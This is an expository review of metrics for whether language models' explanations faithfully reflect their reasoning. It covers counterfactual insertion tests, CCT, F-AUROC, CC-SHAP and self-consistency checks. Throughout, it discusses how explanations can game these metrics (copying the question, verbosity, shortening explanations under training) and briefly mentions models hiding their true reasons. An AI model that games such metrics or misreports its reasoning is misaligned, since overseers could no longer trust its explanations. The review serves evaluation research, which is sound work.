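The formula counts only words that changed the answer, so a model can mention other words without lowering its score. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out that a model can therefore get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, as in the umbrella case. The test remained in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for instance, uses it to evaluate a method for improving explanations, but longer explanations alone could raise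 the score.

The 2025 paper formalizes the objection by calling a metric α-gameable if some model can score at least α on it, given unlimited data, while the model's mentions of inserted words are statistically independent of the insertions' effects. Such a model's explanations carry no information about which words mattered.

The counterfactual test is 1-gameable, where 1 is the maximum score. The proof uses a model that picks its answers at random and copies the question as its explanation. The explanation therefore contains every inserted word, including any whose insertion happened to coincide with a change of answer.

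### Correlational scores

To remove this loophole, the 2024 paper introduced the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which asks whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. It also measures influence more finely. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% may change the answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although the second had a much larger effect. With P(c) and Q(c) as the model's probabilities for answer c before and after the insertion, the size of the effect is

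Vᵢ = ½ Σ_c |P(c) − Q(c)|.

This is 0.97 for "exultantly" and 0.94 for "greyish". The score is the correlation between mentions and effects:

CCT = corr(E, V) = Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē)(Vᵢ − V̄) / √[Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē)² × Σᵢ (Vᵢ − V̄)²],

where Ē and V̄ are averages.

Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, so the 2025 paper proposes phi-CCT, which replaces V with the yes-or-no record of whether the answer changed:

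phi-CCT = corr(E, D).

Using phi-CCT in place of CCT seems to lose little information. Across the models, datasets and prompts in that paper, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, compared with 9% for the original test.

Both correlational scores are at most 0-gameable, because the correlation between two independent quantities approaches 0 as the data grow. (For a model that copies every question, the formula actually gives 0/0, since its mentions never vary. Researchers treat this as 0.)

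The 2024 paper shows the effect of the change using Llama 2-70B, which answered questions from three datasets and imitated the style of the human-written explanations for each. In e-SNLI, the model compares two sentences, as in the museum example. In ECQA, it answers common-sense questions with five options, and in ComVE, it picks the sentence that makes no sense.

| Dataset | Counterfactual test | CCT |
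|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| ECQA | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| ComVE | 0.30 | 0.17 |

ECQA has the best score on the original test and the worst on CCT. Its explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

### F-AUROC

A third score, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a detector of influential words. Its true positive rate T is the original test's score, and its false positive rate F is the share of other inserted words that it mentions. Siegel and colleagues ask the model for explanations of several lengths and plot T against F for each. They add one corner of the plot for never mentioning anything and another for mentioning everything, draw the tightest outline around the points, and measure the area under it. If there is only one point, the area is

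½ + (T − F)/2.

Given enough data, a model whose mentions carry no information has T equal to F at every length, so its F-AUROC is 0.5, the lowest possible value. In a finite sample, such a model will usually score slightly higher, because the outline includes points that fall above the diagonal by chance but leaves out those below it.

These results rule out only explanations that carry no information. A model that mentioned every important-sounding word would get a positive score if such words often change answers. It could do this without using any information about its own reasoning, and another model could do it equally well. A metric that can't be gamed with uninformative explanations can therefore still reward plausible ones.

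### A worked example

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 insertions, of which 20 change the answer. One model writes verbose explanations and another writes terse ones.

| | Verbose model | Terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the 20 words that changed the answer | 18 | 8 |
| Mentions of the other 980 words | 490 | 20 |
| Counterfactual test | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| phi-CCT | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Area from a single point | 0.70 | 0.69 |

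The verbose model wins easily on the original test, which doesn't count its 490 mentions of irrelevant words. It loses on phi-CCT because only 18 of the 508 words it mentions changed the answer (3.5%), compared with 8 of 28 for the terse model (29%). The area score barely separates the two models because it depends on the difference between the mention rates for words that changed the answer and words that didn't, which is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for the verbose model and 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 for the terse one.

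Neither model is more faithful in every respect. The verbose model is better for an auditor who mainly wants to avoid missing an influence, since it left out only two of the 20 words, but the terse model is far more useful for checking whether a mentioned word mattered.

Phi-CCT favours the terse model here largely because so few insertions changed the answer. With k as the ratio of insertions that changed the answer to those that did not, Siegel and colleagues show that

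phi-CCT = √k (T − F) / √[(kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F)].

When k is small, false positives lower phi-CCT much more than missed words do. In the example, k is 20/980. If 500 of the 1,000 insertions had changed the answer and both models had kept the same rates of mention, phi-CCT would have been 0.44 for the verbose model and 0.47 for the terse one. With 800 changes, the verbose model would have scored 0.42 and the terse one 0.32. The explanations are equally informative in all these cases, so the ranking depends on which words the researcher chose to insert.

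Using the same insertions for every model does not fully solve this, because some models change their answers less often than others. If only five insertions in 1,000 changed the terse model's answer, its score would fall from 0.32 to 0.18, even with the same T and F. Phi-CCT can thus give a model a lower score just because insertions rarely change its answers.

T is also uncertain when answers rarely change. With eight mentions out of 20, the 95% interval for T is roughly 0.2 to 0.6, so an experiment this small could not establish much about either model.

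### Results for 75 models

The 2025 study is much larger. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, including 34 that had not been trained to follow instructions, on the same three datasets. They generated random insertions, had a language model rank them by how natural they sounded, and kept the top 5%, which left 20,000 per dataset. They also turned off random sampling so that answers would not change by chance.

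The 41 instruction-trained models received five versions of the prompt. Four asked for explanations that were "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", and the fifth did not mention length. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on CCT and phi-CCT when it wrote concise explanations than when it wrote comprehensive ones. The effect was largest on ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the model's answer. A model can therefore look more faithful just because the prompt asked for shorter explanations.

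Explanation length also confounded the comparison between models with and without instruction training. On e-SNLI, the models without it scored highest on phi-CCT, while on ECQA the instruction-trained models did. The models without instruction training were imitating human explanations, which are shorter than the instruction-trained models' explanations on e-SNLI and longer on ECQA. When Siegel and colleagues plotted T against F, the two types of model often lay on the same curve, with one mentioning more words of every kind. From phi-CCT alone, a reader could have concluded that instruction training harms faithfulness on e-SNLI and improves it on ECQA.

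F-AUROC handles this better because it combines all five lengths. If one model could produce both the verbose and the terse explanations in the worked example on request, its area would be 0.79, higher than either alone. But a model that ignores length instructions has only one point on the curve and scores lower, even if its explanations are as informative as another model's at that length. F-AUROC therefore partly measures how well a model adjusts its level of detail, which is another confound, although Siegel and colleagues regard this ability as part of what the metric should measure.

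The main finding is that larger models within each family scored higher on F-AUROC, and that every metric rose with accuracy on the tasks. Verbosity doesn't explain the trend, because at any given rate of irrelevant mentions, the larger Qwen 2.5 models mentioned more of the words that mattered. Rare changes of answer are also unlikely to explain it, because if larger models are harder to distract, their phi-CCT scores should be lower.

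A more serious alternative is that larger models are better at thinking of plausible reasons. The tasks are ordinary common-sense questions, and a model that answers them well will probably change its answer for the same reasons a person would, in which case a plausible explanation will also be right about the model. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing questions with several routes to an answer, so that the model has to report which one it took, and tasks in which a model has an incentive to hide its reasons. The trend is good evidence that larger models' explanations are more informative on everyday questions, but it is a poor guide to cases where people would disapprove of the true reason.

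A control would help separate the two possibilities. Researchers could ask another model to explain the original model's answers, then compute phi-CCT from the words its explanations mention. If it scored as well as the original model, the original's explanations would reveal no more about which words changed the answers than an outsider could guess.

The largest models in the study are also out of date, and the method may not work on newer ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, including Siegel, argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that existing faithfulness metrics do not suit frontier models. According to a summary of the paper, this is because newer models are harder to bias. The team instead measures whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour on related questions, and finds that the explanations consistently help.

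### Limits of searching for a word

The program that looks for mentions searches for the inserted word or another form of it. It would miss "joyfully" as a paraphrase of "exultantly", and probably "grey" as a paraphrase of "greyish". Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of inserted words, but those explanations came from T5, and a modern chatbot is more likely to rephrase. The search also counts a statement that the word is irrelevant as a mention, and it doesn't check whether the explanation makes sense. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions and found early on that this might introduce other kinds of errors.

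Redundant reasons are a problem for insertions, as they were for Bolla and colleagues' deletions. An insertion that adds a second sufficient reason for the same answer changes little, so an explanation that mentions it counts as a false positive even if the model relied on it. The test also inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so it doesn't measure how models explain the influence of names, numbers or whole sentences. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) works with concepts instead of words. It changes the value of each concept in a question to estimate its effect on the answer, then compares those effects with those the model's explanations imply.

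*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model may also leave out an influence because it compresses its explanation. It proposes sampling k explanations and scoring the probability that at least one mentions the influence. This is a reasonable way to distinguish omission by chance from systematic omission, but like the original test, it rewards a model for mentioning words whether or not they mattered. A model that mentioned any given word 20% of the time, regardless of its effect, would mention it at least once in ten samples with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The score therefore needs to be compared with the same probability for words that didn't change the answer.

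### Training on the score

Whether a metric can be gamed matters most when developers train models to score well on it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. A model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed its answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in their data had changed the answer. Insertions naturally change the answer so rarely that, without this balance, a model could have earned nearly all the reward by never mentioning the inserted words.

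On random insertions, phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. These values can't be compared with those from the 2025 study, because balancing the data raises phi-CCT by itself. In the worked example, balancing raised the terse model's score from 0.32 to 0.47. The improvement within this study is still real, because Cheah and colleagues balanced the test data too. They also trained models on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" and report scores of 0.664 and 0.607, but they give the same two figures for a different experiment, so one pair may be a mistake.

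Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models cheated by copying the question or by shortening their explanations. The models did not copy noticeably more of the question when they correctly mentioned a word. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no inserted word. Shorter explanations lower the risk of a false positive but give the reader less information.

Most of what the models learned was specific to the type of insertion they were trained on. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words, but training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. If the models had learned to report whatever influenced them, the skill should have carried over better. They may instead have learned which adverbs tend to change answers. Cheah and colleagues also recorded which words changed the answer before training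 and did not measure how far the model's behaviour drifted afterwards. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from answers drifting towards the old record.

### Correcting for length by regression

Researchers who suspect that length distorts a score often try to remove its effect statistically. They fit a line that predicts the score from the length, subtract the prediction from each score, and compare what remains.

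This can reverse a result, as Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) found in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a study of systems that retrieve documents and use them to answer questions. In this field, "faithfulness" means the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. It doesn't measure why the model gave the answer, but the statistical problem is the same. Levy and colleagues had a model answer 50 questions under three instructions, with the same documents each time, and had GPT-5.1 score the answers.

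| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Raw score | Correlation between length and score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | −0.06 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | −0.06 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | −0.46 | 0.824 |

The concise answers score 0.18 higher than the verbose ones before the adjustment and 0.11 lower after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that the concise answers initially scored higher only because they had fewer claims to check.

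That conclusion is doubtful. The score is a share, so making fewer claims raises it only if the extra claims in longer answers are worse than the rest, and the judge rated them worse. Levy and colleagues themselves note that verbose answers to one set of questions contained more unsupported elaboration. Someone who asks for a detailed answer gets those unsupported claims, but the adjustment removes them from the comparison.

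The correction also fits a single line to all 150 answers, although length and score are clearly related only in the verbose group and almost unrelated in the other two. As a result, it lowers the scores of short answers as well. Concise answers averaged 40 tokens and verbose ones 249, so probably few from the two groups were similar enough in length to compare directly, and the adjusted scores depend heavily on the shape of the line.

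*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same issue about AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model chooses between another's answer and a reference answer. Its length-controlled version estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. The estimate is reliable only if every model has written both short and long answers, and the benchmark does not check this.

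*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared these estimates with human judgments of GPT-4's answers under different instructions. When GPT-4 was told to be concise, people preferred its answer 10.8% of the time, while the uncorrected benchmark gave 16.0% and the length-controlled version 35.2%. When it was told to improve the quality of its answers, the figures were 66.7% for people, 70.2% uncorrected and 49.4% length-controlled. In both cases, the correction moved the scores much further from the human figures. People may also be biased towards long answers, but more likely the concise answers left out things people wanted and the better answers needed more words.

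Whether to adjust for length depends on why length is related to the score. If a judge prefers long answers regardless of content, length distorts the measurement and adjusting for it makes sense. If an explanation is long because it covers more of the model's real reasons, or because it is padded with irrelevant ones, adjusting for length removes real differences in quality. Difficult questions can also produce both longer explanations and less stable answers. In that case, researchers should compare questions of similar difficulty.

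When an adjustment is justified, trying more than one form of it is a useful precaution. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which studies models' internal states as they reason, compared four corrections for output length, one of which matched outputs of similar length. The paper concludes that length does not explain its main effect on programming problems, but the estimated size of that effect depended on the correction.

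For explanations, insertions that didn't change the answer usually provide a better correction for verbosity than a regression on length. They serve as a negative control, since the share of them that a model mentions directly measures how much its verbosity inflates the original score. In the worked example, the verbose model mentions 90% of the words that changed its answer and 50% of those that didn't, so its explanations do carry information about which words mattered. A regression on length could have removed that difference along with the effect of verbosity.

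## Comparing attributions for the answer and the explanation

An explanation can mention a word that had no effect on the answer, or depend on a word it never mentions. Searching the explanation for an inserted word, as the counterfactual test does, is therefore an indirect way to check whether the answer and explanation depend on the same parts of the question. Researchers can instead estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two sets of estimates, called attributions. Parcalabescu and Frank based their metric, CC-SHAP, on this idea.

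### Shapley values

CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the words of the input, and the payoff is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

Suppose a model has to classify the review "was not good" as positive or negative. A researcher hides different combinations of the words and records the probability the model assigns to "negative". It is 0.5 with nothing visible, 0.7 with only "not", 0.1 with only "good", and 0.9 with both. Showing or hiding "was" makes no difference.

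The contribution of "not" depends on which words are already visible. It raises the probability by 0.2 if it appears before "good" and by 0.8 if it appears after. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the words could appear. "Not" comes before "good" in three of the six orders, so its value is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. The value of "good" is −0.1 and that of "was" is 0. The three values add up to 0.4, which is the difference in probability between showing all the words and showing none.

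For an input of N words, the value of word j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the probability when only the words in S are visible, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word j. A 50-word question has more than a quadrillion subsets of words. Parcalabescu and Frank sample about twice as many subsets as there are words, or 101 in this case, so their values are estimates.

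### How CC-SHAP works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the Shapley value of each input word for the answer, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|. In the example, this gives 0 for "was", 0.83 for "not" and −0.17 for "good".
2. Do the same for every word of the explanation, using the probability of that word as the payoff.
3. Average the results over the T words of the explanation: cⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ rⱼₜ.
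4. Take the cosine similarity between the list for the answer and the list for the explanation.

The score is 1 if the input words contributed in the same proportions to the answer and the explanation, 0 if the two lists of contributions are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose the explanation is just "not good". The contributions of "was", "not" and "good" might be 0, 0.9 and 0.1 for its first word, and 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6 for its second. The averages are then 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35, and CC-SHAP is 0.54.

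### Comparison with earlier tests

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the earlier tests on the same 11 models. Their main comparison uses 100 examples each from e-SNLI, ComVE and a task about ambiguous pronouns. The models' average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The highest came from GPT-2's chains of thought on ComVE, where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%. This is surprising, although a weak model can be self-consistent.

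The tests often ranked models differently. On e-SNLI, the chat version of LLaMA 2-7b did better than the base version on CC-SHAP (0.13 against −0.11) but worse on the counterfactual test (52% against 65%).

Agreement on individual examples was weak too. CC-SHAP matched the counterfactual test more closely than any other test. Even so, across the five tasks, their correlation reached 0.20 in only nine of the 55 combinations of model and task, with a maximum of 0.42, and it was −0.10 or lower in five. With 100 examples, a correlation below about 0.20 is hard to distinguish from chance.

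Parcalabescu and Frank argue for CC-SHAP partly on practical grounds. The metric needs no specially edited inputs, no helper model to write them, and no judgment about whether an explanation mentions something. It also shows which input words contributed differently to the answer and the explanation. They argue that this brings it closer to the model's inner workings than tests that only compare outputs.

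Both advantages are smaller than they sound. Computing Shapley values requires repeatedly hiding words in the question, and each partly hidden question is an edited input. The method also uses the probabilities of output words, not the model's internal computations, so two models that computed the same probabilities in different ways would get the same score.

CC-SHAP was also much more stable than the other tests over three repeated runs. Parcalabescu and Frank explain that the input contributions stay almost the same even when the model writes a different explanation. This stability makes the metric more reliable but could make it less valid, because a metric that hardly changes with an explanation's content can't evaluate that explanation well.

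### What else could move the score

The formula introduces several confounds. One is that it gives every word of the explanation equal weight in the average, so filler affects the score as much as the reason does. Suppose one word of the explanation depends on the question exactly as the answer does, and k filler words all depend, equally strongly, on a different part of the question. The score is then 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.71 with one filler word and 0.32 with three. Filler could also raise the score if it happens to depend on the same words as the answer.

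The division in step 2 adds to the problem because it gives a word that hardly depends on the question the same total weight as one that depends on it heavily. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for words to which the input contributes almost nothing, a case they describe as very rare.

Copying is also a concern because an explanation that merely recites the question can score nearly as well as a better one. If each copied word depends only on the original, every input word contributes equally to the explanation. In the example, reciting "was not good" would score 0.45, compared with 0.54 for "not good". One reason the better explanation doesn't score higher is that writing it draws on the input word "good", which on its own counts against the answer "negative".

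The attribution values also depend on how the researcher hides a word, because deleting it, replacing it with a blank symbol and substituting another word can produce different probabilities.

Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments don't measure the size of these effects. Scoring recited questions would be an easy way to start. Computing time is a practical obstacle, since CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, or nearly seven hours for 100. Small samples also make differences between models harder to detect.

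In a larger study, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced Shapley values with two methods that need less computation and scored about 428,000 explanations by two small Llama models. The first method, LIME, hides random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the results. The second, layer integrated gradients (LIG), adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from an empty input to the real one.

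The scores depended heavily on the choice of method. For Llama 3.1-8B on ECQA, the average cosine similarity was 0.08 with LIME and 0.02 with LIG. When Admoni and colleagues compared word rankings instead, LIG scored higher, at 0.42 against 0.18. Scores for right and wrong answers differed by at most about 0.01 on any dataset. This is decent discriminant evidence, since it suggests that attribution agreement doesn't just measure accuracy.

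### CC-SHAP on compressed models

Developers often quantize models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used CC-SHAP to test whether quantization harms models' explanations. They compared six Qwen and Llama models with their quantized versions on three datasets. They also tested whether explanations reflect a bias planted in the prompt.

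On average, compression lowered CC-SHAP by 0.05 and the planted-bias score by 3.4%, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. The averages conceal some enormous changes:

| Model on e-SNLI | CC-SHAP, full | CC-SHAP, 4-bit | Planted-bias test, full | Planted-bias test, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 41.8% |

The two rows use different compression methods. For Llama, CC-SHAP fell sharply while the other score barely changed. For Qwen, the other score fell by more than half while CC-SHAP rose. The compressed Qwen model did badly on the planted-bias test on all three datasets, so that version may have had a general problem. If so, CC-SHAP's improvement on two of the three is worrying.

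Before compression, the CC-SHAP scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on e-SNLI, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank's models averaged between −0.11 and 0.18 on the same dataset. Newer models may explain themselves more consistently, but differences in prompts or implementation seem at least as likely to account for a gap this large. Until someone runs both sets of models through the same procedure, CC-SHAP values from different studies shouldn't be compared.

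### Testing the attributions

CC-SHAP can only be as good as the attributions it compares. An older way to test an attribution method is to take the words it ranks highest, called the rationale, and see what happens when the model loses them or sees nothing else. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, give the two standard scores in this form, where x is the input, R the rationale and p the probability of the model's original answer:

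comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R)).

In the three-word example, removing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.1, so a method that selects "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.8. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.7, so the method's sufficiency is also 0.8.

Deleting words produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. A drop in probability may therefore come from the unusual input rather than from the model's reliance on the missing words. Shapley values have the same weakness, since most subsets of a question's words are not sentences.

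Longer rationales also have an advantage. A method that selects every word gets a perfect sufficiency of 1 without identifying which words matter. When Zhao and Aletras varied rationale length, both scores tended to rise as rationales got longer. Diagnosticity, here the share of cases in which a metric scored a real attribution above a random one, generally fell.

The proposed remedy, soft perturbation, keeps every word but sets some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. When measuring comprehensiveness, the chance of zeroing each number equals the word's attribution score. When measuring sufficiency, the score is the chance of keeping each number. On four datasets with BERT and similar models, which have long been superseded, this raised average diagnosticity from 0.39 to 0.53 for comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency.

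Random guessing would score 0.50, so the improved metrics were still close to useless at this task. Ties count as failures, which may explain part of the poor result, and some of the attribution methods may have been no better than random. Soft perturbation could also bring the length advantage back in another form, because a method that gives every word a high score erases more of the input. The scores would have to be on a common scale to prevent this.

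Another remedy is to give every method the same number of words. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes this method from a 2025 paper. It compares rationales made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The top three pairs of phrases contain more text than the top three words, so Sun counts the distinct words in the phrases, say 11, and selects enough single words or word pairs to reach the same total. A random selection of similar size serves as a baseline.

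With equal budgets, single words had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Phrases never scored highest, probably because they include connecting words that aren't needed for the prediction. The experiments used BERT and BART, which are small, old models, and equal budgets don't prevent unnatural inputs. It would still be useful to apply the same principle to CC-SHAP by comparing explanations of equal length.

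### Training on attribution agreement

Admoni and colleagues also trained models to raise the agreement between attributions. For each question, a model wrote five explanations of its answer. The researchers scored each explanation by how similarly the input words ranked in attribution for the answer and for the explanation, then paired the highest-scoring explanation with the lowest-scoring one. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation made the model more likely to write the better explanation and less likely to write the worse one.

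Rankings were chosen over cosine similarity because they separated the five explanations more clearly. For Llama 3.1-8B on ECQA with LIME, the worst and best explanations averaged 0.05 and 0.32 by ranking, but 0.077 and 0.087 by cosine similarity. However, a wider spread doesn't necessarily make a metric better, because noise also spreads scores out. Running LIME several times on the same explanation would show how much of the spread comes from noise.

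Training raised that model's average ranking score on ECQA from 0.18 to 0.21, and its worst-of-five score from 0.05 to 0.08. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the worst-of-five score rose from −0.019 to 0.018. Admoni and colleagues report that it nearly doubled, but a percentage change is not meaningful when a score goes from negative to positive. On Qwen2.5-7B, the worst and best scores hardly changed, and the median fell from 0.24 to 0.23.

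Training Llama 3.1-8B only to copy the best explanations lowered its average score from 0.18 to 0.11. This suggests that the best explanations don't share a quality that a model could learn from their text.

The checks for side effects were mostly reassuring. Accuracy on the dataset used for training changed by no more than 1.5%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by less than one percentage point. However, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on another dataset, CODAH, fell from 81.3% to 77.7% after training on ECQA. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average rating was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. With ratings so close to the maximum, the study could have detected a large loss of plausibility but not an improvement.

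None of these checks can show that the explanations became more faithful. The evidence for greater faithfulness comes from the same kind of attribution that supplied the training signal, and the gains largely disappeared when Admoni and colleagues switched attribution methods. For example, models trained with LIG showed little or no improvement when measured with LIME.

LIME and LIG picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures on average, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. They conclude that each attribution method captures a different notion of importance, but much of the signal may instead be noise.

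They reply that cosine similarity, which they didn't train on, rose by up to 92.8%, whereas exploiting the quirks of one attribution method would have lowered it. That increase was from about 0.011 to 0.021. More importantly, cosine similarity and the ranking score use the same attributions, so a model that exploited LIME's quirks could raise both.

A better check would compare a measure that doesn't depend on attributions, such as phi-CCT, before and after training. That measure may not improve. When Sun trained models on individual faithfulness metrics for chains of thought, gains on one metric often failed to carry over to the others.

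## Agreement between intermediate answers, final answers and later checks

When a problem has several steps, researchers can compare more than one answer and its explanation. They can check whether a model's intermediate answers are consistent with its final answer, whether the model accepts its own work when given it again, and how well the written steps agree with each other. Accuracy and agreement are easy to confuse in all of these comparisons.

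### Hypothetical and compositional consistency

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) define two kinds of self-consistency in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. A model is *hypothetically consistent* if it can predict its own output to a prompt when another prompt asks what that output would be. For example, if it names a certain movie as the best of 2022, it should name the same movie when asked how it would answer that question. A model is *compositionally consistent* if its final answer stays the same when a researcher replaces part of the question with the model's own answer to that part. For example, it should give the same running time for "the best movie of 2022" as for the movie it named.

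Suppose four models calculate (17 × 24) + 96, which is 504. In separate prompts, each model also calculates 17 × 24 and then adds 96 to its own answer.

| Model | 17 × 24 | Whole expression | Own answer + 96 | Chen and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 514 | 514 | Consistent |
| B | 408 | 504 | 514 | Inconsistent |
| C | 398 | 494 | 494 | Inconsistent |
| D | 398 | 504 | 494 | Not counted |

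Model A is consistent but wrong because it makes the same addition mistake both times. Model B gets the whole expression right but gives a different answer when 408 replaces the product.

The last two verdicts are odd. Model C's answers fit together, but the definition counts them as inconsistent because the product is wrong. Model D's answers contradict each other but are not counted as inconsistent. Chen and colleagues reason that 398 and 17 × 24 are different numbers, so the two final answers should differ. That is true, but their definition makes the score partly a measure of accuracy. It would be clearer to report separately how often the sub-answers are right and how often the final answers agree.

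### Results for GPT-3 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments between August 2022 and June 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. For the compositional test, they generated 400 random arithmetic expressions with numbers up to 999 and up to five levels of brackets. They also had the models translate questions about US geography into a database query language, and checked whether a correct translation of a phrase reappeared in the translation of the full question. GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 did best, but both were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% on translation.

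In about 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model had the sub-answer right, as model B does. On the translation task, about 41% of the inconsistencies came from a wrong sub-answer, so the odd treatment of model C matters much more there. Across models, arithmetic consistency rose almost linearly with accuracy, partly because the metric never counts a wrong sub-answer as consistent.

In the test of hypothetical consistency, a model read the start of a Wikipedia article or a conversation and tried to pick its own continuation from five options. The other four came from three other models and the original text. The three smaller GPT-3 models were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Text-davinci-003 was right 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on conversations. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on conversations when the continuations were six words long, but 17.9%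 to 27.4% on Wikipedia.

A model could succeed at this task by recognising its own phrasing, without predicting anything. Each prompt also contained between one and ten solved examples, from which the model could learn what the right option usually looks like. Both GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 did better on conversations, where their continuations differed more from the alternatives, as we would expect if they were recognising their own phrasing. Like other self-prediction tests, this one lacks a control in which an outside model sees the same examples and options.

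### Contradictions among simple comparisons

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for contradictions across hundreds of small answers. They had 12 models compare every pair in a set, such as which of two people was born first or which of two US cities lies further east. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline fits its answers. Lin and colleagues arrange the N objects in an order that fits the answers as well as possible and count the answers R that run against it:

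inconsistency = R / [N(N − 1)/2].

The models compared each pair in both directions. A model that always puts the first-named item first therefore contradicts itself on every pair and scores 100%. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Ancient figures | Recent figures | US cities, east–west | US cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
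| o4-mini | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3-8B | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

The better models were nearly consistent about well-known facts and less so about medieval poets. This suggests that the score depends heavily on what a model knows, since a model that has to guess birth dates afresh for each comparison will soon contradict itself. The score still differs from accuracy, because a model that always swapped east and west in the United States would get every east–west comparison wrong and have a perfect inconsistency score of 0.

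Qwen3-235B's results on American cities look suspicious. The model did better than GPT-4o on a family-tree task in the same study (8.8% against 13.7%, where lower is better), so a problem with the prompt, or with how the researchers' program read its answers, seems more likely than an inability to keep the cities in order.

Lin and colleagues also tested models with all the information they needed, such as a chain of directions from each place to the next. They measured how often the answers contradicted the given facts, which they acknowledge is just an error rate. On the chain of directions, GPT-4o had an error rate of about 73% and o4-mini 3% or less. These results show which model can follow a long chain, but they are little evidence about self-consistency.

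A second way of computing the score, used to validate it, moves the objects along a line until their positions fit the answers as well as possible. The two versions had a correlation of 0.982. Because both use the same answers, this shows that the calculation is robust, but not that the score measures the right thing. The second version also gave scores as high as 112%. The best order never gives a score above 100%, so the second version sometimes produced a poor order.

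### When agreement is easy to get

High accuracy forces agreement. If a model answers the whole question correctly with probability a and the substituted version with probability b, and only one answer is correct, the two answers must agree at least

a + b − 1

of the time. With 99% accuracy on both, agreement can't fall below 98%, however the model reaches its answers. With 70% accuracy on both, it could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Current models would make few mistakes on many of the questions that tripped up GPT-3, so tests of consistency need harder questions. It would also help to report how often the two answers agree when the first one is wrong.

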